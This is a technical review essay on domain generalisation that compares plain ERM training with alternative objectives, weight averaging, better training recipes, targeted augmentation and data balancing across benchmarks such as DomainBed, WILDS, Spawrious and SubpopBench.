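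$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted test examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size $S$. The next table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

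| Dataset | Test examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | – | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% |
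| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-ray subset is larger than half its test set. The CivilComments subset could be larger than the table shows, because the next size tried was 50,000. PACS has hardly any such examples, which fits the view that it tests changes of style. On Terra Incognita, the method tended to pick partly hidden animals and infrared images and to leave out animals centred in daylight photographs.

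### Could the selection itself produce the pattern?

When few models are compared, the choice of test images can easily reverse their order. For example, two models with in-distribution accuracies of 80% and 90% might be tested on 100 images. Both models classify 60 of them correctly, only the weaker model is right on 10, only the stronger one is right on 15, and both are wrong on 15, so the stronger model wins by 75 to 70. If six of the images that only the stronger model got right are removed, the weaker model wins by 70 to 69 on the remaining 94. This reversal can happen even if neither model relies on a shortcut.

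Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by choosing the subset with one group of models and computing the correlation with another. If the negative correlation came only from quirks of the first group, it would not hold for the second. In the chest X-ray data, the correlation weakened but stayed negative even when the two groups had different types of architecture. Random subsets kept their positive correlation, and the correlation on the hardest examples was usually near zero, so the method does more than select difficult images.

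The second group of models was tested on the same examples as the first, so the controls show that better models reliably do worse on these examples, but not why. Wrong labels could have this effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which then counts as a mistake. Differences in labelling conventions could also have it. The chest X-rays come from five collections with different annotation guidelines, and a model that learns the training collections' conventions well will make more errors where the test hospital follows different ones.

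Another of their results makes simple labelling errors a less likely explanation. They tested vision-language models, which had not been trained on the benchmark, and found positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the labels in a subset were wrong, better vision-language models should have done worse there too. The cause seems to be something models learn from the training domains, so shortcuts and labelling customs both remain possible explanations.

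The descriptions of the subsets do not settle the matter. In the chest X-ray data, a category of pleural abnormalities (affecting the lining around the lungs) made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set, a difference too small to explain why the correlation reversed. For photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers included "extreme weather conditions" for both PACS and Terra Incognita, but the researchers acknowledge that this approach gave inconsistent results.

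They also write that the findings hold with rank correlation, which a few unusual models cannot distort. That is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments but not for hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the ordinary correlation for the subset of 60,000 slides is −0.62 and the rank correlation is +0.28. A few models with extreme accuracies probably produced the negative correlation, so the 41% in the table is doubtful.

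### Do ERM's rivals win when the shortcut fails?

If misspecified benchmarks fully explained ERM's success, its rivals should win once the test data penalise the shortcut. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) allows this comparison with a benchmark of 152,064 photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, all made with an image generator. In three of its six tasks, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of that breed's images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds. In the other three, each of two pairs of breeds appears with its own pair of backgrounds in training, and the background pairs swap at test time.

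The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, in per cent. CausIRL is another method that matches features across domains, and MMD-AAE combines the MMD penalty with an autoencoder.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 |

CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points with both networks, several times its lead in DomainBed. This is good evidence that the choice of benchmark can hide a method's benefit. But IRM, designed for exactly this problem, lost to ERM with one network and gained less than two points with the other. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, IRM reached only 10% accuracy when training-domain validation was used to select the model. Even a well-specified test won't show a benefit if the method fails to remove the shortcut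 or the selection rule rejects models that don't rely on it.

The comparison somewhat favours ERM's rivals. Every method used the learning rate and weight decay from a 20-trial search with ERM, and the rivals had another ten trials to tune their own settings. Lynch and colleagues also sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard by how well ERM did, which may exaggerate ERM's weakness on the hard ones. With the ResNet-50, CORAL beat ERM by 12.2 points on one of the two easy tasks and trailed it by 2.5 on the other.

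### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell and colleagues asked why last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all methods in SubpopBench, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. The scores varied by similar amounts on both datasets (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement does not arise because all the methods had reached the same ceiling on one of them.

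They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- ERM has to fail on it, meaning that an ERM model's accuracy differs between groups.
- It has to separate the methods, meaning that their worst-group accuracies differ.
- It has to agree most with the benchmarks that measure the same thing.

The third requirement needs a way to say what a benchmark measures. They use a statistic $K$ for how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

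$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test data, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with more weight on small groups. $K$ is high when the extra weight makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable. If $K$ is an average per example, as seems likely from its size, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted model typically assigns the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model does.

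$K$ depends on both how often the attribute and label occur together and how easily a model can learn each of them. It fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and rose when they added noise to the birds.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
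| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – |

The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others declines as the difference between their values of $K$ grows. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition against changed backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only the third. NICO++ has a $K$ below zero, so its difficulty has little to do with spurious correlations. This explains why a method that corrects for them can perform best on Waterbirds but badly on NICO++.

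The verdict on MultiNLI is weaker than the others. Bell and colleagues state that $K$ cannot be compared between an image network and a language model. MultiNLI and CivilComments are their only text benchmarks, so the agreement scores for these two datasets rest mostly on such comparisons.

They also tested whether $K$ helps in choosing a method. For each of eight datasets, they took the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$ and compared it with GroupDRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks. The method chosen by $K$ beat GroupDRO on six datasets, but it did 3.6 points worse on MetaShift, and its average advantage was only about 0.3 points.

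### Does success on one test set predict success on another?

Disagreement also appears within a single language task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT from 2022 and OLMo2 from 2024, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It trained the models on a few examples from one dataset and tested each model on seven others at many points during training.

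Two test scores can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task. Partial correlation removes this effect by predicting each test score from in-distribution accuracy and comparing only the differences between actual and predicted scores. Suppose a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy is predicted to score 55% on one test set and 60% on another, but scores 58% and 57%. The differences are +3 and −3 points. If such opposite differences recur during training, the two test sets have a negative partial correlation.

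No general pattern emerged. The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

A good result on one shifted test set is therefore weak evidence about performance on another. The study covers only one task, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. It tracks changes within training runs, which may be partly random. It does not compare training objectives, so it doesn't show whether a method that beats ERM on one text dataset will beat it on the next.

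Image benchmarks may also lack the failures that the methods are meant to fix. *Do Domain Generalization Methods Generalize Well?* reports that a model's accuracy can vary widely between unseen domains that are equally far from the training domains in its feature space. For models trained with popular methods, the worst domain within a given distance was much harder than the benchmark's own test domain at that distance. However, an algorithm constructed these worst-case domains, and they may never occur in practice.

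### The case for natural shifts

Users face the shifts in *WILDS* in practice. If a correlation holds across most of these shifts, a user may be right to let the model rely on it. In that case, ERM's success on these datasets is useful information, and a benchmark built to reverse a shortcut could lead the user to give up accuracy to protect against a reversal that never happens.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) support part of this defence in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They re-examined a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, in which models that used all the available features did better in new domains than models restricted to causal ones. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal had an unstable relation to the label, while many that they had not classed as causal had a stable one. A feature can predict the label reliably without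 causing it, as symptoms can for an illness.

A small simulation in the same paper shows where the defence stops working. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the feature they call causal, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. A regression on all the features did better than one on $x$ alone when $s$ stayed at 1, and worse when it changed to −1. If the features are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error from $\mathbf{r}$ is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ for the full model and to $s^2$ for the model with $x$ alone. The full model therefore wins as long as $s$ stays above one half. (Since $\mathbf{r}$ helps to generate $y$ in this formula, the simulation really compares stable with unstable features, not causal with non-causal ones.)

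*WILDS* suggests that many real shifts stay on the safe side of such a threshold on average. But average accuracy on a new domain can be the wrong measure even when the domain is realistic. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Other hospitals use chest tubes too, so the shortcut could also raise the model's average accuracy there. But it fails for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet, and they most need the diagnosis.

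## What does improve on plain ERM?

Better training recipes, weight averaging, and changes to the training data that counter a known shift have all improved on plain ERM by more than most alternative objectives have. A good recipe adds about five points on DomainBed's image datasets, nearly half of which comes from weight averaging. Correcting for a known shift can add more than 20 points. Most of these changes keep ERM's objective, so they improve on the usual way of running ERM.

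The usual way of training with ERM is a convention. ERM specifies what to minimise, but not which pretrained weights to start from, how long to train or which weights to keep at the end. DomainBed's ERM even makes slight use of domain labels, by filling each batch with equal numbers of examples from every domain, which gives small domains extra weight.

### The same objective with a better recipe

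In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) keep ERM's loss but change other parts of training. They start from weights pretrained with AugMix, which distorts each image in several ways and trains the network to give consistent answers across the versions. For the first 500 steps they train only the new last layer, because its random weights would otherwise send large, noisy gradients into the pretrained network. They also let batch normalisation, which many earlier methods froze, adapt to the new data.

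A first training run sets the schedule. It lowers the learning rate when accuracy on held-out data from the training domains stops improving, and ends the third time this happens. A second run follows the same schedule on all the training data, including the held-out part. The final model's weights are the average of the weights from nearly every step.

The table shows average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets as the changes are added one at a time, and the loss from removing each one from the full recipe. The separate figures for longer training and early stopping come from the first version of *ERM++*.

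| Change | Average after adding it | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with adaptive batch normalisation | 63.7 | about 0.5 |
| Average the weights | 66.0 | 3.0 |
| Retrain on all the data | 66.5 | 1.2 |
| Train up to four times as long | 67.0 | 0.5 |
| Train the last layer first | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| Stop when validation accuracy levels off | 67.6 | – |
| Start from AugMix weights | 68.9 | 1.3 |

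Weight averaging accounts for 2.3 of the 5.2 points and the AugMix weights for another 1.3. (The paper's PACS figure for the recipe without averaging, 72.3%, is probably a misprint for 82.3%, which fits the stated average.) The 1.2 points for retraining on all the data come almost entirely from DomainNet, where accuracy fell from 50.8% to 45.8% without retraining. Adding retraining earlier in the sequence gained only 0.4 points on DomainNet, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

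On these datasets ERM had scored 64.2% and CORAL 64.5%. The strongest specialised methods were a combination of MIRO and SWAD, at 68.1%, and DiWA, at 68.0%, which averages the weights of separately trained models. ERM++ beats both only when it starts from the AugMix weights. With the older ImageNet weights that those methods used, it scores 67.6%.

The specialised methods also add less to a good training recipe than to a weak one. DiWA adds 3.8 points to ERM but 0.4 to ERM++, and MIRO adds 1.7 to ERM but 0.5 to ERM++. Without the longer training, ERM++ scores 68.4% and uses half as much computation as MIRO and a fifteenth as much as DiWA.

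Choosing better pretrained weights is hard because ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide. The ResNet A1 weights score 80.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.0% for AugMix and 76.1% for the older weights. But in the ERM++ recipe without longer training, the A1 weights gave only 62.3% on the five datasets, while AugMix gave 68.4% and the older weights 66.6%.

With a transformer backbone, ERM++ scored 78.6% and ERM scored 61.1%. Much of this gap probably comes from ERM damaging the pretrained features, since CLIP averages 68.3% on the same datasets without further training. ERM++ started from DINOv2 in this comparison, but it still scored 76.9% when started from CLIP.

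The gain also appears on satellite images, which look little like the photographs in ImageNet. On FMoW, Teterwak and colleagues report 48.1% for ERM++ and 43.6% for ERM. Without the AugMix weights, ERM++ still reaches 47.4%. The independent evidence is weaker. When Napoli and Borin tested ERM++ on phone sensor data, it gained only 0.8 points on new datasets, which was not statistically significant.

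### Techniques from ordinary training

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) had already credited the best results to techniques that improve accuracy on familiar data. Their paper, *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, reports 76.1% accuracy for ERM over six datasets and 73.5% for CORAL, the best of ten other methods. ERM had an advantage in that comparison because it ran on a stronger backbone, Inception-ResNet. In an appendix, however, they reran the other methods on the same backbone over five datasets. ERM scored 82.7%, DANN came second with 81.8%, and none of the ten methods beat ERM on any dataset.

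They also measured what each choice contributed on PACS, using oracle selection. With the same optimiser and augmentation, replacing ResNet-50 with Inception-ResNet raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.0%. Augmentation added 2.5 points on the larger network.

They credit an even larger gain to the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent scored 89.0% on Inception-ResNet, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, scored 77.7%. I doubt this gap would remain after better tuning. Their ResNet-50 scored only 74.1% with Adam, while DomainBed's ERM reached 85.5% with the same backbone and optimiser. They also note that Adam's results depended strongly on the learning rate.

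### Averaging the weights

Ordinary training keeps the weights $\theta_t$ from a single step $t$. Weight averaging replaces them with the mean over many steps, from $t_s$ to $t_e$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e} \theta_t$$

*SWAD* starts averaging the model's weights when the loss on held-out data from the training domains first stops falling, and ends when that loss has clearly begun to rise. Its mean accuracy across the five datasets is 66.9%, 2.7 points above the better-tuned ERM baseline of 64.2%. Adding CORAL's penalty to SWAD gains only another 0.4 points.

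The SWAD paper attributes the gain to flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. Suppose the loss at a distance $\theta$ from the bottom of a valley is $50\theta^2$ in a steep valley and $\theta^2$ in a flat one, and a new domain moves both valleys by 0.2. A model at the old bottom now has a loss of 2 in the steep valley and 0.04 in the flat one. Training tends to end near the edge of a flat region, and the average of the weights from many steps lies closer to its centre. The paper proves an upper bound on the error in a new domain that depends on the highest training loss near the chosen weights, which is smaller in a flat region. But the bound also includes the divergence between the domains, which flatness does not reduce.

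*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer et al., 2022) raises two objections to the view that weight averaging works because it finds flat minima. The first is that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat minima directly, does worse than averaging in new domains. This is not decisive, because the SWAD paper found that averaging reaches flatter minima than SAM on PACS. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that combining SAM with averaging helps on familiar data but not in new domains.

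Their own explanation starts from a similarity. If the weights of $M$ models are close together, a model with the average weights predicts nearly the same as the average of the $M$ models' predictions. For squared loss, its expected error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all training runs. The variance measures how much predictions differ from run to run, the covariance measures how far the averaged models deviate in the same direction, and $\bar\Delta^2$ grows with the distance between their weights.

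If a single model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12, its expected error is 0.16. Averaging 20 such models lowers the expected error to about 0.149 if their predictions have a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.103 if the correlation is 0.5. Averaging more models can't lower it below the squared bias of 0.04.

This decomposition predicts that averaging should help when a new domain contains unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches after training on photographs. The training data constrain the predictions on these inputs less, so the variance rises. Ramé and colleagues prove this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. If the relation between input and label changes instead, the bias rises, because every run learns the same wrong rule. They report that averaging fails in this case, on Colored MNIST.

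DiWA is designed to reduce the covariance term. Models from a single run resemble each other, so DiWA fine-tunes many models from the same pretrained weights, with different hyperparameters and data order, and averages their weights. One version averages all the models, while the other ranks them by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the averaged model does not get worse on the validation data. The shared starting point and a narrow range of hyperparameters keep the models similar enough for averaging to work. DiWA reaches 68.0%, 1.1 points above SWAD, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single network.

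Averaging more diverse models does not always help. Teterwak and colleagues trained a specialist for each domain of DomainNet and averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 46.1%, compared with 48.0% for averaging weights from different training steps of one general model and 44.1% for ERM. They suggest that each specialist had too little data.

Averaging also makes model selection easier. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) tracked accuracy during training on PACS and Terra Incognita. Without averaging, accuracy in the new domain fluctuated, so the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy could perform poorly there. Averaging reduced these fluctuations. The full method combines the predictions of several averaged models and scores 72.5% on Office-Home, close to DiWA's 72.8%, but it has to run several networks for every prediction.

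### Augmentation aimed at a known difference

The largest gains on realistic image data come from knowing what differs between the domains. Hospitals stain tissue slides with dyes, and the colours vary between hospitals for reasons unrelated to cancer. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) randomly varies the stain colour of the Camelyon17 slides during training, so the model cannot rely on it. For the camera-trap photographs in iWildCam, the paper cuts out the animal and pastes it onto another background associated with the same species.

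The table shows accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1, which weights every species equally, for iWildCam. Both are measured on new domains.

| Training | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| RandAugment (general-purpose) | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 |
| CORAL | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| IRM | 62.4 | 27.8 |

Varying the stain colour raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 25 points, while CORAL and IRM did slightly worse than training without augmentation. Varying the colour also raised accuracy at the hospitals seen in training, from 89.3% to 96.7%.

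The augmentation has to match the shift. On recordings of bird calls from new locations, colour jitter (which presumably acts on images of the sound) lowered macro F1 from 27.8 to 26.1. Combining jitter with pasting the calls over other background sounds raised it to 37.8. The user therefore has to know which differences between domains are unrelated to the label. If stain colour did carry information about a tumour, randomising it would destroy that information.

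In *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), Robey and colleagues try to learn the transformation from data, and report gains of up to 30 points over earlier methods. They train MUNIT, a network that redraws images in a different style, on unlabelled images from the training domains. They then train a classifier to be accurate and to give nearly the same prediction for an image before and after it is redrawn. Unlike the stain augmentation, their method adds a constraint to ERM's objective.

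No one has to name the relevant difference between domains in advance, but the training domains must show it, and redrawing an image must not change its label. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the right label for a given input is the same in every domain. Colored MNIST, one of the test datasets, breaks this assumption because the chance that a red image has label 1 varies by domain. Recolouring can still help there because it makes colour useless for predicting the label, whichever colour is associated with label 1.

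The scores for both approaches come from the papers that proposed them, and DomainBed's original comparison included neither approach. Robey selected models using the extra validation domains on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and by holding out one training domain at a time on PACS and Colored MNIST, so those results are not directly comparable to DomainBed scores that use training-domain validation. At least one later paper, *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), takes up the targeted approach.

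### When the source of the data predicts the label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, from May 2026, found that simple balancing helps under provenance shift, where ERM fails badly because the link between source and label changes. For example, a hospital might supply training notes chosen because they were likely to mention drug abuse. Once the model is in use, the hospital sends all its notes, and a much smaller share of them mention drug abuse. A model that has learned to associate that hospital's abbreviations with drug abuse will then overestimate it there.

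The experiments create this shift by selecting which texts to keep. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other are positive. At test time the two shares swap. In both sets, half the texts are positive and half come from each source, so only the link between source and label changes. A model that predicted the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% at test time.

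The researchers fine-tuned BERT with 16 hyperparameter combinations per method. Three of the six datasets combine texts from different sources. In the other three, an attribute such as the patient's sex serves as the source. The table shows average worst-group accuracy after the shift, in per cent. LISA blends pairs of examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels.

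| Method | Different sources | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57 | 38 |
| Downsampling | 65 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 64 | 56 |
| LISA | 62 | 60 |
| Last-layer retraining | 60 | 52 |
| IRM | 59 | 42 |
| CORAL | 58 | 39 |
| GroupDRO | 57 | 38 |

The four methods that clearly beat ERM all balance the training data in some way. Downsampling and upsampling break the link between source and label by making all four combinations equally common. The two rare combinations each make up 10% of the training data and the two common ones 40% each, so balancing them requires a weight of 2.5 for each rare example and 0.625 for each common one. LISA's gain may come from balancing too, since ordinary Mixup scored only 58% and 39%.

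GroupDRO fails here because it treats each source as a group, rather than each combination of source and label. A model that relies only on the source is wrong on 20% of the training texts from each source, so neither group is worse than the other.

ERM still performed poorly when the researchers used test data to choose its checkpoint. But they chose only among checkpoints from runs whose hyperparameters they had already selected on validation data, so this "oracle selection" may have missed a better ERM model with different hyperparameters. ERM's performance also varied by task. It scored 83% on drug abuse in clinical notes but 37% on deaths in hospital.

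Balancing requires knowing each training example's source and having enough examples of every combination. With hundreds of sources, the rarest combination would limit how much data remains after downsampling. The experiments use only two sources at a time and test an artificial link of only one strength and direction.

### What the successes have in common

Most successful changes keep ERM's loss and give training something the pooled data lack. Better pretrained weights bring in knowledge from other data, and averaging models removes errors that vary between them. Varying the stain colour, balancing the data and retraining the last layer on balanced groups all use knowledge of which correlation will fail. Domain-informed ERM gives the model information about the domain it is working in.

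Changing the loss can also work. CORAL's penalty beat ERM by seven points on Spawrious. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a clearer case by changing how they split PACS. They withheld a randomly chosen domain for each class, rather than one whole domain, so the network saw every domain but not every combination of domain and class. The domain then helps to predict the class in training. In a simpler test, they trained a network on art paintings and tested it on sketches, and it scored 61.7%. When they replaced the painted giraffes in the training set with sketched ones, the network labelled every test sketch a giraffe, and accuracy fell to 13%.

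On the new split of PACS, ERM scored 79.6%. Sivaprasad and colleagues' own method, which switches off the one-third of features that most influence domain prediction, scored 88.8%. Their version of domain-adversarial training scored 86.2%, although on the ordinary split it had scored 86.4% against ERM's 89.1%. Removing domain information helped when the domain was a misleading clue to the class but hurt otherwise. The details of the method also mattered, since DANN, another domain-adversarial method, scored only 74.4% on the new split.

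Other gains fit the pattern less well. The specialised methods in MMDG-Bench also beat ERM when trained on a single domain, so they probably make better use of combined inputs and do not depend on knowledge of a shift. In the clinical simulations, penalties beat ERM under an extreme spurious correlation but still did worse than guessing.

Even a method designed for a known shift can do worse than ERM if it suits the model badly. Backdoor Adjustment, which was built for shifts like those in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, predicts the label separately for each possible source and averages the predictions, weighted by how common each source is. It did worse than ERM on three of five datasets, including a drop from 83% to 52% on drug abuse in clinical notes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* used default hyperparameters and notes that the method's inventors did not intend it for fully fine-tuned language models.
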